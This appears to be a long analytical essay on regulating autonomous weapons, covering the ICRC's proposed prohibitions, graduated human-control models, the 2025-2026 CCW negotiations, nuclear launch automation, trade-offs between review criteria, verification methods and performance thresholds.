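Some proposed criteria depend on what a particular use of a system could do. The Patriot's automatic settings, for example, would have put far fewer people at risk over an empty sea than they did over Iraq in 2003. The relevant facts are whether the system attacks people or objects, whether civilians are nearby, how large an area it covers and for how long, how many attacks it can make, whether anyone can call it back, and whether a mistake could escalate the conflict.

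Older laws of war already regulate weapons by their consequences and circumstances of use. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons forbids aircraft to drop them on a military target within a concentration of civilians, although the same bomb may be lawful against a similar target in open country. Officials can apply both rules without knowing much about how the weapon works inside.

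A criterion based only on consequences would cover far too many weapons. An ordinary howitzer, for example, can kill civilians many kilometres away, and its shells cannot be recalled once fired. The main proposals therefore first select weapons by another test, usually autonomy, and then use the consequences to decide how strictly to treat each one.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and limit

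The best-known proposal of this kind is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position on autonomous weapons, published in May 2021. It would prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target people, according to *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, a summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon can be unpredictable by design or because of how someone uses it.

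For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommends a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgment about a specific attack
- on the situations of use, for example only places where there are no civilians
- on how people and the machine work together, so that someone can supervise it and switch it off in time

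A tank or a warship is military by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a bus, which is a military target only while soldiers are using it. If a weapon is programmed in the morning to attack the bus, the bus might be full of commuters by the afternoon. But limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would put armies at a considerable disadvantage. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in civilian pickups and vans, which an autonomous weapon could not attack under this rule even when they were full of ammunition.

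The proposed ban on targeting people depends on what triggers the weapon. The ICRC's suggested wording covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person and any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", much like the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew. This distinction is a little arbitrary morally, but inspectors can apply it by finding out what the sensors are set to detect.

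The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting someone the law protects, including soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A tank generally remains a lawful target until its crew abandons it or surrenders, but a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering. Supporters of such weapons could answer that a future model might recognise surrender better than a frightened young soldier does. That would not address the ICRC's other concerns, which are that police forces might adopt the weapons for use where the law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that criminals and armed groups might obtain them.

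| System | What sets it off | Treatment under the Red Cross recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | A ship's hull or its effects on the water | Prohibited if nobody can predict what it will hit, otherwise limited in time and area |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A fast object flying towards the ship | Allowed at sea with a crew supervising |
| Harpy | A radar signal | Allowed within limits, if it attacks only military radars and no civilians are near |
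| Drone with a learned model | A picture that the model labels as a target | Prohibited against people, limited against tanks |
| Database recommending people | A person's records | Not covered, because an officer decides |

The database in the last row targets people, can produce thousands of names, and often names people who live among civilians. Yuval Abraham's sources said the Israeli army often struck suspects at home. The database probably has the most worrying consequences of the five systems, but the Red Cross limits don't cover it because they apply only to autonomous weapons. A military that wanted to cover it would have to apply the same questions to software that recommends attacks.

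### A tank-hunting drone in two places

Suppose a drone uses a learned model to search for tanks. It flies at 100 kilometres an hour, and its camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, so it searches 25 square kilometres in half an hour. Suppose the model mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank. The expected number of mistakes is the area searched, times the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, times the chance of mistaking each one.

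In a desert with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the drone passes 50 of them, so it should make a mistake on about one flight in 20. In a city with 1,000 vehicles per square kilometre, it passes 1,000 in just over a minute and will probably dive on a civilian vehicle within the first few minutes. These figures are invented, and they assume the same error rate per vehicle in both places, although a model trained on desert images might well make more mistakes in a city.

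The two flights differ only in location, but the Red Cross recommendations would allow the first within limits and exclude the second under their proposed limit on situations. The other criteria would treat both flights alike. In both, the drone picks its own targets, so it needs senior review under Directive 3000.09, and it depends on machine learning.

The same arithmetic shows what each limit achieves. On a three-minute flight over the desert, the drone passes a tenth as many civilian vehicles as on a half-hour flight, so it should make a tenth as many mistakes. Limiting the number of attacks caps the harm. The drone in this example destroys itself when it attacks, so it can hit at most one wrong vehicle, while a drone carrying eight bombs could hit eight. The ability to recall the drone helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the drone strikes.

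### Matching the level of control to the use

The Red Cross position mostly sorts uses into allowed and forbidden. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, proposed a more graduated model in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that no single level of control suits every weapon, because a rule strict enough for a machine hunting people in a town would stop a ship from shooting down a missile. Their model builds on a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most control to least:

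1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Approval (level 3) could be enough when people have already chosen the target during planning, or in simple surroundings such as the high seas. A veto (level 4) could be enough for a weapon like the Phalanx that only defends against incoming objects. Level 5 would generally be unacceptable, unless the area and time were so narrow that a person had really chosen the target.

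The model clearly places the burden of proof on a military that wants less control. That military has to point to an agreed exception, which the American standard of "appropriate" judgment does not require. However, agreeing on the exceptions would be difficult, and a long list of them could become a technical catalogue that quickly goes out of date.

The scale also measures who performs each step, not how well they perform it. An officer who picks names from Lavender's list is at level 2, which is within the default, even if each choice takes 20 seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the person to prevent mistakes as well as carry responsibility, so they would presumably object to a choice that quick, but officials who checked only the level would allow it.

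### The two-tier text at the United Nations

Diplomats have tried to turn similar ideas into international law under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 member states and regulates particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

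Most supporters of new rules favour two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking the laws of war, and restrict all others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) puts the organisation's two prohibitions in the first tier and its limits on use in the second. Because only the first tier is a ban, states that own Phalanx guns have less reason to dispute the definition of an autonomous weapon.

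The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The word "combination" could cover a drone together with the server that chooses its targets, an arrangement CSIS fears the Pentagon's directive would miss. A database that recommends people as targets is still outside the definition as long as an officer decides on each attack.

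By July 2026 the chair had a fuller draft, which the ICRC describes in its August paper. It prohibited weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It called for human judgment and control and for specific measures to achieve them. It also required testing in realistic and variable conditions and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

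The July draft did not ban targeting people, and it dropped the December version's rule that autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. Without these limits, the first tier added little, since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The new obligations were mainly in the second tier's rules on testing, reliability and control.

On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats had the group delete some of those rules, according to a Washington Post account relayed by 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deleted rules required that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review the targets an AI system identifies before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled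 to keep up with the changes. The Post also noted that several clauses in the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the deleted ones. The United States may therefore have objected less to the practices than to an international text that requires them.

The group's chair later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

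Support for negotiating was broad by then. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that would negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them members of the convention, and 130 that had expressed general support for a binding instrument. But states had endorsed the text before the September cuts weakened it, so their support may not extend to the new version. The states with the most to lose from a rule are also unusually active. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session, eight opposed a binding instrument, and Russia spoke the most.

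### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention decides by consensus, so either country alone could block the proposal.

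*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate's wording was cut back overnight. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Prohibitions and restrictions were the two tiers, so the new mandate doesn't commit anyone to a two-tier structure.

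The expert group now has until 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also "glass half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

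Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments have done this before with landmines. After the convention's members could agree only on modest limits in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a full ban elsewhere and finished it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could be much stricter than anything the convention's members will agree to, but it would probably not bind the countries that build most of the weapons.

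### Nuclear launch

A criterion based on consequences gives its most extreme result when applied to decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which the Geneva talks do not cover. Many people think no error rate could justify letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon, though for most weapons a low enough one could in principle justify giving the machine more freedom.

Part of the case is statistical. A system that checks once a minute whether an attack is under way, and falsely detects one only once in a billion decisions, would make about 526,000 decisions a year. Over a century, it would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is that low, testers would need about three billion realistic trials without an error. Nobody has such data, because real nuclear crises have been rare.

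On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, apparently because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. One lucky judgment does not show that people are reliable, and the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification. But Petrov used common sense that the system's designers had not built in.

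The statistical case for a ban depends on performance, so a much better system would weaken it. The argument for a ban regardless of performance is that detecting an attack does not settle whether to retaliate. Even if a computer established with certainty that missiles were coming, leaders might decline to kill millions of people in return, or might wait to learn whether the launch was an accident. Accuracy scores do not measure whether that choice is right, and nobody could correct a wrong choice afterwards.

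The opposing argument is based on deterrence. An enemy that believes it can kill a country's leaders before they order retaliation may be tempted to strike first, and a machine that retaliates automatically would remove that temptation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this case for the United States in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, arguing that faster missiles leave a president too little time to respond. The Soviet Union built a system with a similar purpose, Perimeter, although by most accounts it left the final decision to launch to officers in a deep bunker.

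The argument for automatic retaliation is stronger for a country whose weapons could all be destroyed in one strike. Countries with missile submarines have another way to guarantee retaliation. British prime ministers write letters to submarine commanders with instructions in case the government is destroyed, so the prime minister makes the decision in advance and the commanders carry it out. For these countries, an automatic system would make retaliation slightly more certain, but it would also create a new way for a false alarm to start a war.

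In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no equivalent public promise by then.

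All of these are political statements that a later government can withdraw, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems to verify them. A US declaration on military AI in February 2023 asked other states to make the same promise, but the version that dozens of them endorsed that November left it out.

The American wording is wider than a ban on automatic launch, since it includes *informing* the decision. A president might have only minutes to act on a warning. If a machine-learning model has combined the sensor data into a single figure, say a 97 per cent chance of attack, the president has little to check it against. A ban that covered only the launch command would not apply to that model.

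### Deciding years before the battle

The main objection to this approach is that if the need for review depends on facts known only on the day of the attack, the review comes too late to change the weapon's design. A commander knows where the weapon will fly, who lives there and how long the attack will last, but the developers and the officials who bought it had to decide on its oversight perhaps ten years earlier, when nobody knew which war it would be used in.

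Officials can avoid much of this problem by approving a weapon only for stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly define the roads, weather and speeds for which self-driving is allowed. An approval for the tank-hunting drone might limit it to four listed tank models, open country at least five kilometres from any town, and 30 minutes and 25 square kilometres per flight. Its developers would then know what to build and test, and a commander who wanted to use it in a city would need a new approval. The senior review under the 2023 directive already does part of this by checking the time and area of attacks.

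Until officials set such limits, it makes sense to classify a weapon by the most dangerous use its design permits. Manufacturers could then get a lighter review by building the limits in, which would be a better incentive than rewarding them for adding an approval button.

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Software can count minutes and attacks fairly reliably. It can also keep a drone inside a boundary if the drone can determine its position, but jamming satellite navigation is one of the most common forms of electronic warfare. A drone that loses its position would have to stop searching. In Ukraine, a large share of flights might then end without an attack, and units would be tempted to turn the restriction off.

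The presence of civilians is harder to predict. A map can mark towns, but residents may leave at night along a road that planners had marked as empty. The approval can require the commander to check recent reconnaissance before launch and set a maximum age for it, such as two hours, but the images may still not show everyone. A limit based on civilian presence therefore depends as much on the unit's discipline as on the system's design.

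Escalation is the hardest consequence to predict. A Harpy that destroys an air-defence radar in a conventional campaign has worked as intended, but if the radar also warns of nuclear attack, its owner may think that a nuclear strike is about to follow. The weapon's engineers could not have known which radars had this second role. Armed forces already keep lists of places that nobody may attack without permission from senior command, and approval of the weapon could require it to load the current list before every launch. This safeguard would work only if someone had recognised the radar's warning role and added it to the list.

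## The trade-off between coverage and tractability

A military can use autonomy, machine learning, human approval or consequences as a criterion to decide which systems get extra review. With any of these criteria, it may miss a system that needs review or flag one that doesn't.

A criterion's *coverage* is the share of the systems needing review that it flags. Its *needless inclusion* is the share of the systems it flags that do not need review. Suppose 40 of a military's systems need review, and a criterion flags 30 of them along with 20 that do not need it. Its coverage is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, and its needless inclusion is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent.

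Both figures depend on which systems "need" review, and people disagree about that. Someone who worries mainly about wrongful deaths would include the naval mine, while someone who worries about unpredictable software might not. Even when officials agree on the purpose of review, they can't be sure which systems need it until they have examined them. If they examine only the flagged systems, they will learn how many they reviewed needlessly but not how many they missed. They can estimate coverage by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged systems.

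### What makes a criterion tractable

*Tractability* is how easily and consistently officials can apply a criterion with the evidence they have. It depends on what evidence the criterion requires, how often different assessors agree, how much work each assessment takes, and how hard the criterion is to evade.

The evidence for a criterion has to exist when officials decide whether a system requires human oversight. A developer can list a drone's learned components during design, but nobody can say at that stage how many civilians will live where a commander eventually uses it.

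A ministry could measure agreement by giving two officials the same files and comparing their answers. The raw percentage is misleading when few systems qualify. If each official flags one system in ten at random, they will still agree on 82 per cent of the files, because both usually answer no. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Two officials who flag systems at the same rate and agree on 90 per cent of the files exceed chance by only 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.44 out of 1.

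Nobody seems to have published such a test for any of the four criteria. Simmons-Edler and colleagues designed their machine-learning criterion to be "tractable for policymakers", but they don't report whether other people would classify their 26 example systems the same way.

Assessors seem likely to disagree about newer products. Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which software would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's categories. Assessors might classify it as an autonomous weapon system if they focus on the word "execute", or as decision support if they focus on the proposals.

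Applying a criterion takes developers' time as well as officials'. A criterion is harder to evade if escaping it means giving up performance rather than changing a label. Relabelling is a real temptation, since defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, as Just Security points out. Removing the dangerous feature to escape a criterion does not count as evasion.

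### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice, between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

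Rules therefore become more efficient than standards as the number of cases grows. Suppose a ministry needs 1,000 hours to agree on a detailed list of features that trigger review, and five hours to check each system against it. A one-line standard, such as "systems that pose a serious risk", takes 100 hours to agree on and 50 hours to apply to each system. The two take the same total time for 20 systems. For 200 systems, the list takes 2,000 hours and the standard takes 10,100.

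A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) points out that tax codes make far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax. Detail is also less of a burden than it seems when most people can ignore it. Most drivers will never learn complicated rules about which roads may carry hazardous substances, but the few who regularly carry such loads will. Similarly, a detailed section on chatbots that suggest munitions would create almost no work for the makers of naval mines.

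Much of this analysis concerns laws that penalise harm after it occurs, but a weapons review works more like a licence. Kaplow argues that accurate decisions are worth more in licensing because they directly affect what people do next. That is a reason to spend more on classifying weapons than the hours alone would justify.

Even a well-written rule will lead to some wrong decisions. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. Officials could instead judge each driver individually, but then the age would be only a rule of thumb, and they would need the time and information to judge everyone well.

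Officials can correct a rule by exempting cases it covers or by adding cases it misses. In Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, admitting a guide dog seems a smaller use of power than extending the ban to bears and pigs, although both would serve the rule's purpose. With weapons, adding a system may be the smaller use of power, because it mostly creates work, whereas exempting a flagged weapon lets it reach the battlefield without extra scrutiny. It would make sense to let fairly junior officials add systems and to reserve exemptions for senior ones.

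### Two criteria and a limited number of reviews

Broad coverage helps only if someone has time to review the systems a criterion flags. In a hypothetical example, a military has 200 systems, 40 of which need review. Criterion A is narrow and flags 20 systems, 16 of which need review. Criterion B is broad and flags 120, 36 of which need review.

If reviewers take the flagged systems in random order, the share of needed reviews that actually happen is:

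effective coverage = coverage × min(1, reviews available ÷ systems flagged)

The "min" caps the second factor at 1, because spare review time adds nothing once there are no systems left to review. The 60 available reviews are enough for half of B's 120 systems, so B's coverage falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

| | Criterion A | Criterion B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Needless inclusion | 20% | 70% |
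| Effective coverage with 60 reviews | 40% | 45% |
| Effective coverage with 40 reviews | 40% | 30% |
| Effective coverage with 20 reviews | 40% | 15% |

At about 53 reviews, the two criteria find the same number of systems that need review. With fewer reviews, the narrow criterion finds more of these systems, even though it flags fewer of them, because reviewers using the broad criterion spend most of their time on harmless ones.

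There seem to be no public figures for how many weapons the Pentagon could review in a year, so outsiders can't tell which kind of criterion would suit it. One hint is its budget request, which Liang reports would cut funding for its testing office by two-thirds. If a cut that size reduced 60 reviews to 20, B's effective coverage would drop from 45 to 15 per cent, and A's would not change.

The formula assumes that the military fields systems nobody had time to review. If every flagged system has to wait for its review, none is fielded unreviewed, but the last of B's 120 systems would wait three years at 40 reviews a year. Pentagon leaders are already impatient with delays of this kind. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to reform the department's historically lengthy approval of counter-drone weapons.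 Delay can also get soldiers killed if enemy drones attack them while they have nothing to shoot the drones down with.

Developers may also notice that reviewers cannot keep up. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that when a government doesn't enforce a rule, people can tell fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity, and can break the rule to some extent without being punished. An unenforced standard is harder to interpret, so people may keep complying. At 40 reviews, two-thirds of the systems that B flags go unexamined, and a contractor whose last three products were among them will probably take less care over the fourth. A vaguer criterion might keep contractors careful for longer, but only while they are unsure whether officials can enforce it.

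### Ranking the flagged systems first

B does badly with 40 reviews because the reviewers choose systems at random. The result changes if a quick check moves the more worrying systems to the front of the queue.

Suppose officials read a short file on each of B's 120 systems and sort the files into a high pile and a low pile. The high pile has 48 systems, of which 27 need review, and the low pile has 72, of which nine do. If officials spend all 40 reviews on the high pile, they will reach 22 or 23 of the systems that need review, which raises effective coverage from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. With 60 reviews, they can finish the high pile and start on the low one, which raises effective coverage to 71 per cent.

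The check itself takes time. If it takes a twentieth as long as a full review, checking 120 files takes as long as six reviews. The remaining 34 reviews give effective coverage of 48 per cent, still above A's 40 per cent. B loses its advantage once each check takes about a tenth as long as a full review.

If B flags everything that A flags, officials could also combine them by reviewing A's 20 systems first and then B's other 100 in random order. Twenty of those 100 need review, so every 20 reviews should find four of them. Effective coverage would be 50 per cent with 40 reviews and 60 per cent with 60. This does at least as well as A or B alone at every level of capacity, so a government does not have to choose between them.

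Any screen becomes less reliable as developers learn what puts a system in the low pile. If officials spend all 40 reviews on the high pile, nine systems that need review go into service without it, and nobody notices the mistake. Officials could instead use four of the 40 reviews to check systems picked at random from the low pile. They would find only one system that needs review every two years on average, and would miss about two a year that they would have caught in the high pile. But over several years, the random checks would show whether the screen still worked.

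### The four criteria compared

The next table applies the four criteria to the five test systems. The autonomy column uses the Pentagon's senior review. The approval column exempts any system whose attacks a person approves. The consequences column extends the Red Cross's questions to software and is based on the most dangerous use each system's design permits.

| | Autonomy | Machine learning | Lack of human approval | Consequences of use |
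|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | No, excluded by name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx | No, exempt as a supervised defence | No | Only in automatic mode | Yes, but a light review if limited to open sea |
| Harpy | Normally yes | No | Yes, if it roams | Yes |
| Drone with a learned model | Yes, if it picks its own targets | Yes | Yes, if it picks its own targets | Yes, but a lighter review if limited to empty country |
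| Database recommending people | No, not a weapon | Yes, if a learned model does the matching | No | Yes |
| Evidence needed | Modes, settings and crew tactics | Which parts are learned and what they affect | Who approves each attack, and when | Permitted targets, places and durations, and civilians nearby |
| Easiest evasion | Deliver the weapon with its hunting mode switched off | Add a rule-based fallback and call the model optional | Add an approval button | Promise a narrow use and widen it later |

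The consequences criterion covers all five systems, but it would also cover a howitzer, so on its own it has the same problem as criterion B. The machine learning criterion requires the simplest evidence, because a developer's engineers know which parts they trained, but it misses three of the five systems. Between them, the autonomy and machine learning criteria cover the Harpy, the drone and the database. A military could flag any system that meets either criterion and then rank the flagged systems by their consequences, which would put the database near the top and a drone limited to empty desert near the bottom.

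Adding an approval button is the easiest way to evade the criteria, and leaving a hunting mode switched off is almost as easy. Officials can deal with a dormant mode by classifying a weapon as if every available mode were switched on, whatever the buyer intends. A promise to use a weapon narrowly is harder to enforce, because a commander may break it years after the developer made it in good faith.

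Closing these gaps would make a criterion longer and harder to read, but it may still save effort overall. Kaplow observes that people devise complicated schemes to avoid simple tax laws, so a more complex law that blocks these schemes can reduce what people spend on them.

### What a foreign inspector can see

A ministry buying a drone can refuse to pay until it gets the design documents, but an inspector from a rival country may see only the outside of the drone or its wreckage.

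*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and experts from either side could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. No such measurement shows whether a drone's software waits for human approval, and techniques for working out what a neural network does are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

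Because a weapon's autonomy can be a software setting, inspectors would have to examine the software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to consider that far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, adds that human control means less in a weapon with such a setting, because people can change their choices more easily than the weapon's engineering.

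Inspectors could apply a criterion based on hardware much more easily. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) points out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since most of them have no room for a crew. But the ban would also forbid thousands of weapons that a person steers and fires. About 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon, as Altmann concedes.

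Outsiders can learn more after an attack. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage and swarms too large for human operators to coordinate. If the wreckage has no means of receiving remote commands, the drone probably chose its own target. These signs are suggestive at best. Hundreds of drones following pre-programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

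Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. The Harpy is a counterexample because it was hunting radars by itself before such chips existed. A missing chip is better evidence that a weapon does not rely on a large learned model, so checking for one helps an inspector apply the machine-learning criterion more than the autonomy criterion.

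Altmann proposes a more reliable way to check for human approval. During each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, while the weapon kept its own log. The military would keep both records and compute a short code, called a hash, from each. Changing a single bit of a record would change its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. An international organisation would collect the hashes soon after the attack. Months later, when the records no longer mattered to the fighting, it would ask for some of them and recompute their hashes. A match would show that nobody had altered those records.

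The scheme would cost little, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But the records would show only that someone approved an attack, so they could be flawless even if that person approved it carelessly after a few seconds. Loitering munitions also destroy their own logs when they strike, so Altmann would have them send the data to the control station first. They cannot do this while the enemy is jamming their radio.

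The timing of a check also matters. *AI Verification* (2021) quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who thought effective verification should detect a violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. A check several months after the attack would not meet that standard, although it might deter a government that expected to be caught.

The consequences of using a weapon are often the easiest thing for outsiders to observe. Satellite images and witnesses can establish that a drone hit a bus in a town, even if nobody can establish who or what chose the bus. A treaty might therefore limit where attacks can happen and what they can target, while each country decided which of its own weapons to review based on whether they use machine learning or autonomy. Some governments might accept a treaty without inspections. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University,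 calculates that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and describes this arrangement as fragile.

### When a better design helps

The trade-off is hard to avoid when officials would have to do most of a review just to find out whether a system needs one. They can more easily improve a criterion when an easily checked fact distinguishes many of the harmless systems from the dangerous ones.

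One way to use such facts is to presume that every flagged system needs review unless its developer proves otherwise. Schauer thinks many legal rules already work as presumptions that good enough reasons can overcome. The developer is well placed to supply the proof, and Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when the regulated party can obtain information much more cheaply than the government can.

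As with the machine-learning test, a presumption saves little work if the developer has to prove that a model is reliable, but much more if the developer only has to prove a fact about the design, such as that the model's output never reaches the targeting software. In the invented example, suppose the developers of 50 of B's harmless systems can prove this. Seventy flagged systems remain, and reviewing 40 of them in random order raises effective coverage from 30 to 51 per cent. If six systems that need review also escape because of false or mistaken proofs, effective coverage is still 47 per cent.

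Developers might abuse the arrangement. Kaplow warns that when rules are more precise, some people who report on themselves gather information only to work out how best to report. A contractor could, for instance, define "targeting software" so narrowly that its model falls just outside the definition. Officials could discourage this by checking a few accepted proofs each year and withdrawing approval from any system whose developer misled them.

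Another option is a regularly revised list of systems that always need review and systems that never do, with a general test for everything else. Two officials with the same list will nearly always agree, and each check takes minutes. The exemptions are riskier, because an update could give a harmless camera drone the ability to pick targets. Each entry should therefore name a software version and expire when that version changes substantially.

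Countries could revise such lists together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a standing international forum to keep its oversight standards up to date, much as engineers revise internet protocols, while each government tests its own systems. This would be quicker than amending a treaty, but rivals would have to trust each other's tests, which they have few ways to check.

Officials revising a list also need to know what the last version missed. The Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. If one type of unlisted drone appeared in it repeatedly, officials would have good reason to add that type to the list. But the repository would depend on units reporting their own near misses, and an operator whose drone almost hit an ambulance may choose not to report it.

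## Performance thresholds

Once a criterion has put a system under review, officials must decide how well the system has to perform. A performance threshold is a measured level that a system must reach before a military may use it in a given way. The criterion helps officials choose what to measure because it reflects a concern about how a particular function might fail. For example, a tank-hunting drone falls under the machine-learning criterion because its model might mistake other vehicles for tanks in unfamiliar terrain. The threshold might therefore be that the model mistakes at most one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank in each type of terrain where the drone will fly.

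The figure of 10,000 does not come from the criterion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call for "context-shift performance thresholds" for conditions unlike the training data, but they propose no values and leave those to an international process.

Each of the five test systems has a different failure to limit:

| System | Failure that matters most | What a threshold could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Explodes under a civilian ship | Share of passing civilian ships that set it off |
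| Phalanx | Misses a missile, or fires at a friendly aircraft | Missiles missed, and friendly aircraft engaged |
| Harpy | Attacks a transmitter that is not a hostile radar | Share of other transmitters that it matches to its list |
| Drone with a learned model | Takes a civilian vehicle for a tank | False identifications in each type of terrain |
| Database recommending people | Names someone who is not a fighter | Wrong names left after an officer has checked them |

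### What to measure

Six measures cover most of these failures:

- **Missed targets:** the share of real targets that the system fails to find.
- **False identifications:** the share of other objects that it wrongly labels as targets.
- **Unintended engagements:** attacks on anything the commander did not mean to attack, whatever the cause.
- **Loss of accuracy under distribution shift:** how far the scores fall when conditions change.
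- **Calibration:** whether the system's confidence matches its results, so that about 90 in every 100 objects it labels with 90 per cent confidence really are targets.
- **Veto time:** how long a person has between seeing what the system is about to do and the last moment when stopping it would work.

Some of these measures conflict. If engineers set a drone to attack only when its model's confidence score is very high, it will make fewer false identifications but miss more tanks. A threshold for one kind of error means little without a threshold for the other, because a drone that never attacks would meet any limit on false identifications.

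Unintended engagements can have causes outside the model, as the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 shows. According to CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, the Patriot system misclassified a Navy jet as a ballistic missile, although an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. The Patriot operator had not looked at the available information, and planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A limit on classification errors would cover only the misclassification. CNA wants international talks to focus more on preventing unintended engagements, whatever their cause, and less on whether a person pulls the trigger.

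### Why accuracy misleads

Developers most readily quote accuracy, the share of all objects that a model labels correctly. It is a poor basis for a threshold because real targets are usually rare.

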